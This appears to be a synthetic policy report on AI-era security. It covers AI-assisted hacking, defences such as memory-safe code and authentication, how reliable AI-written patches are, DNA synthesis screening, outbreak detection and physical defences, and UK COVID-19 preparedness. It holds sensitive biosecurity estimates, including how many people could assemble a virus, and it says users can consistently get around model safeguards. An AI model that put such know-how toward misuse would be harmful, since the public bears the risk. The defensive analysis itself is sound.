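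Less dramatic attacks also increased that autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) covers a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It added that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

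That finding is encouraging, but the centre can assess only the attacks that someone detected, and novel attacks are more likely to escape notice. Good practice also includes patching promptly, which gets harder as attackers speed up. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) is more pessimistic, judging that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Both assessments can be right if effective defences exist but many organisations have not installed them.

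### Defences that do not wait for a patch

Some measures protect a system from flaws that nobody has found or fixed yet. Anthropic recommends several, including secure default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs. These measures become more valuable as attackers take less time to exploit newly discovered flaws.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most memory errors. In older languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory it has already given up. Attackers can often use such a mistake to take control of the machine. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 catalogued flaws with public details, and 65 of them were memory errors of these kinds. That share may be unusually high, because many of the projects are written in C and memory errors often cause crashes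 that are easy to confirm.

Google's experience suggests that adopting memory-safe languages works without a complete rewrite of existing code. The company reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, after its engineers began writing most new code in these languages and left much of the old code alone. Errors tend to be concentrated in recent code because people find and fix many of the older ones over time.

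But memory safety would not have prevented the wolfSSL certificate flaw, which was a mistake in what the program checked. It also would not have helped with one of the two flaws that Anthropic found and attackers have used. That flaw let outsiders read the database of Ghost, a publishing platform written in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe.

Network separation limits how far an intruder can go, for example by keeping office computers apart from the machines that control a factory. If an intruder has to cross four boundaries, with an independent 50% chance at each, a single attempt succeeds about 6% of the time. But AI makes repeated attempts cheap. AISI's simulated attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar each. After 20 attempts at the same odds, the intruder has a 72% chance of getting through. If staff notice and lock the intruder out after three attempts, the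 chance is about 18%. Separation therefore needs people or reliable software to watch for intruders.

Strong authentication requires something besides a password, such as a physical key or a code from a phone, so it can stop a criminal who has stolen or guessed the password. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. A second login step might have prevented that takeover. Strong authentication does not protect against flaws that bypass the login altogether. Anthropic's dashboard lists one such flaw in the messaging platform Rocket.Chat, which gave an intruder full administrator powers.

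| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe code | Most memory errors, including undiscovered ones | Mistakes in logic, such as faulty identity checks | Retraining programmers and replacing old code |
| Network separation | An intruder's spread to other systems | Damage to the first system | Redesign and continuous monitoring |
| Strong authentication | Use of stolen passwords | Flaws that bypass the login | Equipment and help for users |
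| Automated repair | Delay in writing a patch | Delay in installing it; faulty patches | Skilled review |

An organisation with little money should usually begin with strong authentication, because it can buy the tools ready-made and introduce them within months. Memory-safe code takes longest to introduce and is mainly up to software makers, but their customers benefit just by installing the product.

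### How well AI repairs software

AI could help by writing patches if the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can write them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Without human help, the finalists' systems searched real open-source programs for 70 flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA reported that together they found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11.

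Later tests on harder flaws have gone less well. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws that had recently appeared in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the results for 6,080 patches:

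- 26.0% fixed the flaw and left the program's behaviour alone.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour.
- 53.9% failed to fix the flaw or introduced a new one.

More than a third of the successful patches blocked the particular attack used as a demonstration and left its underlying cause in place.

DARPA's results look better partly because the tasks were different. Its organisers planted the flaws, and the ones the systems repaired were mostly ones they had found themselves. Mierczuk and colleagues chose difficult cases and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might. Their 26% therefore does not predict results on routine repairs, and newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

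Telling a good patch from a bad one is a more lasting problem. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by the group that won DARPA's contest, describes a typical automatic check, which applies the patch, compiles the program, runs its existing tests, and repeats the input that originally caused a crash. A patch can pass every step and still be wrong. Gatti tested five models on 20 real flaws, and the best repaired half of them. The most dangerous failures were patches that looked right and passed every visible test but left the flaw intact. A maintainer who accepts such a patch may close the report and stop looking for the flaw.

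AI-written patches make repairs less work but still require an expert. A programme run by the security company Trail of Bits sends maintainers fixes as well as reports. Across 70 codebases, it has reported 2,036 potential bugs, and maintainers have accepted 466 fixes, equivalent to 23% of those bugs. This rate is almost double that of Anthropic's open-source reports, though the two programmes cover different projects and may differ in how serious the bugs are. Another 213 fixes are waiting for a decision, and even a finished patch has to wait until a maintainer has time to read it.

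### Who lacks the staff or money

Volunteer maintainers feel the shortage first. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a free program for copying files to online storage, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most seem to have been worth reading, so he could not ignore them. He used AI to sort the reports and draft fixes, but they still took up a huge amount of his time.

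Money for finding flaws does not automatically reach the maintainers who fix them. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers handle reports of flaws. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that funders should also consider a project's general health, including whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation. A project with one exhausted maintainer remains fragile even if every flaw found this year is fixed.

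Some companies now sell early access to security fixes. Saini's *AI Openness* describes schemes that collect AI-discovered flaws privately, prepare fixes in secret, and deliver them to paying subscribers or approved members before the public gets them. Chainguard's Athena, launched in June 2026 with members including Cisco and the bank BNY, is one example. The companies have a reasonable argument for secrecy, because attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. But a small hospital that can't pay for early access gets the fix later than a bank that uses the same software and can pay.

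Many organisations that use software without developing it have no one to install the fixes they receive. A large company can test an urgent update overnight, but a school may share one technician with several other schools. Some utilities also struggle to install fixes because they cannot stop their plants for an update. Telling these organisations to patch faster is of little use unless someone pays for the work or does it for them.

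Software makers can take over some of this work by installing updates automatically, turning on strong authentication by default, and hosting the software themselves so that one repair protects every customer. The Next Web reports that Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, which helps only the customers who can keep up. Schools that ran their own print servers had four days to act in August. If the supplier had run those servers, its engineers could have fixed all of them at once.

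## Detecting and blocking engineered outbreaks

A computer owner can install a software patch in minutes once someone has written it. The nearest equivalent in biology is a vaccine, which takes months to develop and has to be given to people one at a time. Society therefore needs protection that works before a vaccine exists.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes three layers of protection against engineered outbreaks. Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of SecureDNA, a foundation that develops screening for DNA orders. Delay keeps dangerous knowledge and materials away from people who would misuse them. If delay fails and someone releases a pathogen, detection finds the outbreak while it is still small. Defence then stops people from infecting one another, even without a treatment.

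### How many people could start an outbreak

Esvelt estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over 20 years, and he estimated that at least three times as many scientists in related fields had similar skills. The United States trains about a third of such scientists, so the world total is roughly (2,500 + 7,500) × 3. The estimate is based on qualifications rather than demonstrated ability. Esvelt also wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic, and that this gap in knowledge was what prevented misuse.

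Very few of those scientists would want to hurt anyone. If one person in a million is a potential mass killer, the low end of Bostrom's guess, the expected number among 30,000 scientists is 0.03. If AI gave the same skills to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30. The estimate of 0.03 is probably too low, because someone intent on mass killing may seek out the training. A trained virologist joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme three years later.

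Much depends on how far AI helps people without training. Esvelt cites earlier research finding that advances in biotechnology typically took five years to spread from leading laboratories to undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students. An AI tutor might shorten those periods. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the models' safeguards.

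A model's high test score is weak evidence of what a novice could do at a laboratory bench with its help. Uplift trials test this more directly. Bengio and colleagues make them a research priority, along with agreed thresholds for how much help is too much.

AI also helps experts. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes researchers who used an AI model trained on genomes to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Some were different enough from known viruses to count as new species. This result concerns the most a specialist can achieve, which planners should consider separately from what novices can do. In June 2026, IFP judged that the world was approaching but had not reached the point where many more people could carry out sophisticated biological work.

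### Delay: restricting knowledge and materials

Esvelt wants to restrict knowledge through a "pandemic test-ban treaty" against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics. He was alarmed by a publicly funded effort to find such viruses in animals and publish their genomes in order of threat. The researchers meant well, but he thinks a published list would let one person start several pandemics at once. He also wants laboratories to be liable and insured for catastrophic accidents, so that they bear some of the cost of their risks.

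The main restriction on materials is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Companies that screen check the sequence against a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. They can then refuse a worrying order and report it to the police.

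IFP and its partners compared this checkpoint with more than 200 others, including the sale of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic requires synthetic DNA. An order for a particular sequence reveals far more about a buyer's intentions than an order for petri dishes, and only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) classifies DNA synthesis screening as prevention. In the five-stage scheme of Bernardi and colleagues, it counts as adaptation because it changes neither AI models nor users' access to them. Screening applies when someone tries to obtain DNA, which even a novice with an excellent AI tutor still has to do.

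### Why many companies do not screen

An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade. Other companies don't screen, or screen badly. The IFP report describes its own 2025 test, in which a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome was delivered to a shared office and nobody asked any questions.

Companies are reluctant to screen orders for synthetic DNA because screening costs them money, while the benefit goes to everyone else. They also see little risk, since nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Checking customers is more expensive than checking sequences, which free software can do, because someone has to look up each customer's employer, publications and any sanctions against them.

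AI can take over much of that work. According to IFP, one study found that AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's contribution to biosecurity, through uses like this, deserves at least as much attention as its dangers.

Researchers have also used AI to test the screening software itself. A Microsoft-led study in 2025 found that the software could miss dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, and developers patched their tools in response. Horvitz (2026) reports a harder test of four patched tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific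 officer, still sees an urgent need for methods that do not rely on comparing sequences.

One option is to watermark AI-designed proteins. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that does this without impairing the proteins' function. A DNA company could treat the watermark as a sign of where a design came from. But a developer has to build the watermark in, and a user who controls an open-weight model may be able to leave it out, so a missing watermark would be weak evidence that a design wasn't made with AI.

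### How much coverage is enough

IFP argues that screening can work without covering every company, as long as attackers can't tell which ones screen. It cites the precedent of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

The comparison with car theft is less reassuring than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars and is likely to take one with a transmitter eventually, whereas someone seeking dangerous DNA might need to succeed only once. Thieves also want to avoid prison. Esvelt thinks governments can be deterred, and extremists partly, but not the people he calls zealots, who want mass death for its own sake. The fear of being stopped before an attack might still deter a zealot, though less strongly.

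In IFP's own model, partial adoption of screening helps less than the LoJack comparison suggests. Screening achieves almost nothing when few companies do it, but its benefits grow rapidly once more than 50% to 60% take part. IFP's target for 2030 is that over 80% of companies screen and 90% recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

Suppose that 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who chose a company at random would be caught 72% of the time, which cuts successful orders by a factor of about 3.6. Esvelt's claim that screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold applies only to a secure system that covers everyone. If the buyer knew which companies did not screen, the chance of being caught would fall to zero. For this reason, IFP opposes publishing lists of companies that screen.

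Geography makes the target harder to reach. The table uses IFP's figures for companies that make gene-length DNA.

| Places where every company screens | Share of the world's companies |
|---|---|
| United States | 25% |
| United States and EU | 36% |
| United States, EU and China | 69% |

American and European laws would therefore fall short of the 50% to 60% at which screening starts to work well, unless companies elsewhere screened voluntarily or to keep foreign customers. Some do, and a German company adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market could spread screening abroad more effectively than diplomacy. But China matters most, because a third of the companies are there.

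### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas the old framework relied on companies to vouch for themselves.

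The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except during limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticisms that biosecurity experts made to *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the policy but thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy those machines back. Drew Endy of Stanford University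 doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties.

A future president could also withdraw the policy, so NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has its own bill, and NTI hopes Congress will combine the two early in 2027.

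Other governments are at a similar stage. The proposed EU Biotech Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lists differing or absent national screening rules as a problem. According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the act would introduce common duties to screen and report, including for benchtop machines. New Zealand has a bill, and the UK government has named mandatory screening as a priority.

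The expected costs are modest. IFP cites research by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. The net gain would be £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which nobody can measure, but screening would still roughly pay for itself if the benefits were only a third of the estimate.

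### Detection: finding an unknown pathogen

If someone gets the DNA and releases a pathogen, the first sign would ordinarily be a cluster of sick people. Doctors may take that for influenza, and laboratories usually test for diseases they already know. Metagenomic sequencing avoids both problems by reading all the genetic material in a sample, whatever it comes from. It works as follows:

1. Staff collect sewage from a treatment plant or an aircraft, or nasal swabs from arriving travellers.
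2. A laboratory extracts the genetic material and reads a very large number of fragments.
3. Software matches the fragments to known organisms, most of them harmless bacteria.
4. Analysts look for dangerous sequences that should not be there, and for any sequence whose share keeps growing from one sample to the next.
5. If something looks suspicious, the laboratory builds a specific test for it and health officials look for patients.

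Esvelt claims this method can reliably detect every biological threat that spreads exponentially. An attacker might disguise a pathogen's sequence, but an outbreak still has to grow, and analysts can see that growth without knowing what the sequence does. The claim holds only if the samples contain enough of the pathogen. Seasonal viruses grow exponentially too, so analysts need a quick way to rule them out.

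Sewage sampling covers everyone who uses the drains, sick or well. Travellers are a much smaller group, but they come from many places, and Esvelt expects a deliberate attack to begin at airports. Sampling both would help make up for the weaknesses of each.

### How much time sensitivity buys

The benefit of a more sensitive detection system depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days, a tenfold increase takes 3 × log₂(10) days, or about ten. A system that detects an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease therefore gives about ten days more warning than one that detects it at one in 100.

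| Share of people infected at detection | Number in a city of 1 million | Extra warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 days |

The extra warning costs money because the laboratory has to read more fragments. Suppose that a share a of the fragments would come from the pathogen if everyone were infected, that a proportion p of people are infected, and that analysts need to see k fragments before they notice. The number of fragments to read is then

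n = k / (a × p)

With illustrative values of k = 100 and a = 1 in 100,000, the laboratory must read a billion fragments to detect the outbreak at one infection per 100 people, and ten billion at one per 1,000. Each time the laboratory doubles its sequencing, it detects the outbreak one doubling time, or three days, earlier. The first ten days of extra warning therefore require nine billion more fragments, and the next ten days another 90 billion. A laboratory with a fixed budget also gains three days whenever the price of sequencing halves.

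Faster processing may be a cheaper way to gain time. If a laboratory takes a week to collect, read and analyse a sample, infections grow about fivefold in that time, so an outbreak sampled at one in 1,000 would be reported at one in 200. Cutting that week to two days would gain five days without reading any more fragments. Ten days of argument among officials over whether an alarm is real would cancel the advantage of the more sensitive system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring for this sort of failure.

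### Defence: stopping transmission

Detecting an outbreak only begins the response. Esvelt's goal for defence is to eliminate the virus while keeping food, water, power, law enforcement and health care running. He doubts vaccines could arrive in time, so he relies mainly on physical barriers between people and the pathogen.

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other person. This average is called the reproduction number, R. If R starts at 3, the defences together have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections for the outbreak to shrink.

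A respirator filters the air its wearer breathes. In a powered respirator, a fan draws the air through the filter, which makes breathing easier over a long shift. Esvelt wants one for every essential worker, and he wants them to be comfortable and even stylish so that workers will wear them. He also wrote that such devices still had to be proven reliable, and that even the best-prepared countries lacked enough protective equipment for most of their key workers. A government can hand out a stockpile within days, but a factory that starts production after the outbreak begins will supply most of its customers too late.

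Air filtration protects everyone in a room, including people who refuse to wear anything. Suppose that ventilation replaces the air v times an hour, and a filter cleans the equivalent of another c roomfuls. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of the pathogen falls to

v / (v + c)

of what it was. With two changes of air an hour and a filter that adds four, a third of the pathogen remains. The formula assumes that the air mixes evenly, so it overstates the protection for two people talking face to face.

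Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates pathogens instead of trapping them. Esvelt favours low-wavelength lamps that shine on occupied rooms. He says overhead lamps can reduce pathogens in the air and on surfaces by more than 90% in seconds. In 2022 he wrote only that the light "appears" to be harmless to people, and that caution is important for lamps installed above desks and hospital beds for years. As with filters, owners have to install the lamps before they are needed, and fitting out every school, office and train in a country would probably take years.

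| Measure | State of the evidence | Main cost | Time to deploy | Must the pathogen be known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Sound principle; reliability of new powered designs needed proof in 2022 | A device for each worker, storage and training | Days from a stockpile | No |
| Air filtration | Sound principle; weak at close range | Machines, electricity and new filters for each building | Days for portable units in stock; years for whole buildings | No |
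| Germicidal ultraviolet light | Rapid reduction in pathogens; less certainty about long-term safety | Lamps and installation in each building | Years for wide coverage | No |
| Vaccines and drugs | Strong once trials succeed, but unknown for a new pathogen | Research, factories and delivery | Months at best, years for the whole world | Yes |

None of the physical measures has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose half of all infections happen in buildings with ultraviolet lamps, and the lamps prevent 90% of those. That prevents 45% of all infections and reduces R from 3 to 1.65, so the outbreak still grows. If respirators prevent 40% of the remaining infections, R falls to 0.99 and the outbreak slowly shrinks. However, killing 90% of the pathogen may not prevent 90% of infections, since a small dose is sometimes enough to infect someone.

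### Vaccines and the 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Meeting it would be a major achievement, but a fast outbreak could spread widely in that time. If infections doubled every three days without limit, one infection would grow to more than the world's population by day 100. If one person in 1,000 were already infected, everyone would be infected in about 30 days at that rate. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or stay at home, but many people have died by then.

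The vaccine would arrive in time only if other measures had slowed the disease. If respirators, cleaner air and fewer meetings stretched the doubling time from three days to 30, infections would grow about tenfold in 100 days, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Most people would still be healthy when the vaccine was ready, so it could protect them.

Vaccines can also take years to reach people after they are ready. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, but IFP notes that low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. In June 2026, IFP judged that the response to an attack in the near future would look much like the response in 2020, with lockdowns while each population waited for vaccines. It expects better defences to take years to develop and deploy, even with AI speeding up the research.

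Several pathogens released together would strain vaccine development further, because each might need its own vaccine, trials and production line, while the same respirator or filter would work against all those that spread through the air. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation is prioritizing measures that work against many pathogens for a similar reason, because AI could help people create a wide range of threats. Respirators and filters would not stop a pathogen carried by food, water or insects, so the response to one would depend much more on identifying it and developing a treatment.

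## What COVID-19 showed about preparedness

The closest precedent for planning around AI deployments that nobody can prevent is the British government's pre-2020 plan for a pandemic it did not expect to be able to stop. The government abandoned the plan when COVID-19 arrived.

### A plan to manage deaths

The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, after a mild swine flu pandemic in 2009 and 2010. In *Module 1* (2024), Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, explains what officials assumed and where they went wrong.

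Officials planned for an influenza virus that would make half the population ill and, without effective treatment, kill 2.5% of those who fell ill. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). Their stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

They prepared to manage these deaths because they thought containing a new virus, either abroad or on arrival, was almost certainly impossible. They did not expect local restrictions even to delay its spread. The government would therefore encourage healthy people to carry on as normal, with basic precautions, and rely on them to follow advice voluntarily.

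Hallett describes two alternatives, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation slows an epidemic and lowers its peak, so hospitals can treat more of the sick, although a similar number of people eventually catch the disease. Suppression reduces infections until the epidemic shrinks, which protects most people at least for a while. The 2011 document described the effect of mitigation as uncertain and did not mention suppression.

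British officials were right to expect that a new virus would reach the country, but they were wrong to treat its spread through half the population as equally certain. That assumption was easier to defend for influenza because, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, planners hoped to have antiviral drugs at once and a vaccine soon afterwards. Neither existed for COVID-19 when it arrived.

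### What Britain left unbuilt

UK officials had no system to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, although they believed that a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything". In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, the chair calls such a system one of the first lines of defence against a pandemic.

Before COVID-19, Britain tested, traced and isolated people on a small scale. During the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, the National Health Service in England set up a programme for rare and very dangerous infections. Its four centres for airborne diseases had two beds each. COVID-19 spread too widely for this programme, and the pandemic plan covered a different disease. Hallett writes that nobody adequately explained to her why there was a gap between the programme and the plan.

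The plan also did not set out a range of responses to diseases of different severity, or the costs and side effects of each response. The Treasury had no plan to support people who had to stay at home for months. The government later estimated that COVID-19 would cost the UK more than £376 billion in public spending.

Two exercises in 2016 exposed some of these weaknesses. Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The exercise produced 12 actions, including plans to expand testing and to compare quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign them to anyone, and some remained unfinished.

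Exercise Cygnus simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic and involved more than 950 people. It concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. The BBC reports that by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations, partly because they were also preparing for the country to leave the European Union without a deal.

When COVID-19 arrived, ministers set the plan aside and improvised. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what one would achieve. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, called the plan "woefully inadequate", although he had been responsible for it since July 2018. Officials had noted in 2018 and 2019 that it needed a "refresh", but they had only minor changes in mind.

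### South Korea after MERS

South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during a large MERS outbreak in 2015. Hallett describes how the country then built spare hospital capacity for isolating patients, including rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and organised public and private laboratories into a network that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used these resources to find and isolate people with COVID-19. Taiwan drew on its experience of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), another coronavirus disease, and combined rapid testing with quarantine and early travel restrictions.

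British officials discussed the Korean outbreak during Exercise Alice and asked for a briefing paper, which the health department never produced. In September 2020 the department admitted that a better understanding of Asian countries' responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, went further and told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown. That is plausible, but Britain would also have needed to start using such a system before there were too many infections to trace.

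The death figures offer some support for trying to contain the virus. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* identifies seven places with fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 combined than expected from past trends, including Taiwan, Japan, New Zealand and Iceland. South Korea is not among them, so its reforms did not prevent every extra death.

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compares 193 jurisdictions over the same two years. Five had an explicit strategy of keeping the virus out or eliminating it. After adjustment for age, those five had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the others had 167 more than expected. Geography probably explains part of the difference, because islands averaged 65 extra deaths per 100,000 and other places averaged 194. The five still did much better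 than the average island, but five cases are too few to isolate the effect of policy.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted results

Britain also had reassurance from the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked it near the top and the United States first. The index scores countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on wider conditions such as government effectiveness. Another measure, the Joint External Evaluation, is a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO).

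Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether such scores predicted results in 177 countries up to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those people died. The analysis had three stages:

1. They estimated what each country's results would have been if it had matched the world average on factors such as age, income, altitude and season.
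2. They compared the adjusted results with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.
3. They checked whether trust and corruption were also related to vaccination and to how much people reduced their travel.

Neither preparedness measure was meaningfully linked to infections or to deaths per infection. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, though not fewer deaths per infection. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut global infections by 13% (uncertainty range 6% to 18%). Doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40% (24% to 51%).

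There are good reasons to doubt that trust alone would have had so large an effect. Trust between people tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, but the study considered each measure separately. Many of the infection figures are also very uncertain. The estimate for Afghanistan is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range of 507 to 1,111. Bollyky and colleagues say their study was not designed to identify causes.

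Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable result. They thought that earlier comparisons made well-prepared countries look worse than they were, because those countries tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely. They therefore used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and calculated this ratio for 183 countries:

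ratio = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate in age group i in the United States, and pᵢ is the number of people in that group in the country under study. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if each age group had died at the US rate.

Suppose the American death rate is 0.05% for people under 65 and 1% for everyone else. A country with 8 million younger and 2 million older people would expect 24,000 deaths, so 12,000 actual deaths would give a ratio of actual to expected deaths of 0.5. A country with 9.5 million younger and 500,000 older people would expect 9,750 deaths. The same 12,000 deaths would give it a ratio of 1.23, so the younger country did much worse.

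Before this adjustment, the index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11), which could easily be due to chance. Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. With national income also taken into account, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (the average ratio was 1.79).

However, this result depends on death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the link disappeared. Only the score for wider social and political conditions still predicted fewer deaths. Isaac also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

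Both studies used the institute's estimates, so different death counts cannot explain why they disagree. They may disagree partly because Bollyky and colleagues analyzed infections and deaths per infection separately. If preparedness cut each by 10%, total deaths would fall by 19%, but each effect might be too small to detect. The 2022 study also adjusted for more differences between countries.

Better record-keeping can distort simple comparisons between countries. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete data. Comparisons also depend on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the UK, those with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic but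 fewer by July 2021.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the uncertainty by limiting their analysis to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. The index may therefore mostly reflect wealth and capable institutions, though splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect.

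| Study | Places compared | Result for countries with higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 countries | No meaningful difference in infections or deaths per infection |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 countries | Fewer excess deaths on one of three sets of estimates |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | More deaths at first, fewer by July 2021 |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 countries with complete records | Fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but a weaker link among similar economies |

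A high score was thus weak evidence that a country would do well. Preparation may still be useful, since a country can score well on an index for having and rehearsing a plan, whether or not the plan suits the next disease. Britain had a plan and had rehearsed it, but Hallett remarks that if anyone had asked what the country was prepared for, the only answer would have been to carry out the 2011 strategy.

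### What vaccines achieved

The evidence for vaccines is much stronger. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021.

The researchers built a model in which people move between being susceptible, infected and immune, and fitted it to each country's deaths to estimate how easily the virus was spreading at each point in time. They then ran the model again with the same estimates but no vaccines, and subtracted the deaths in the first run from the deaths in the second.

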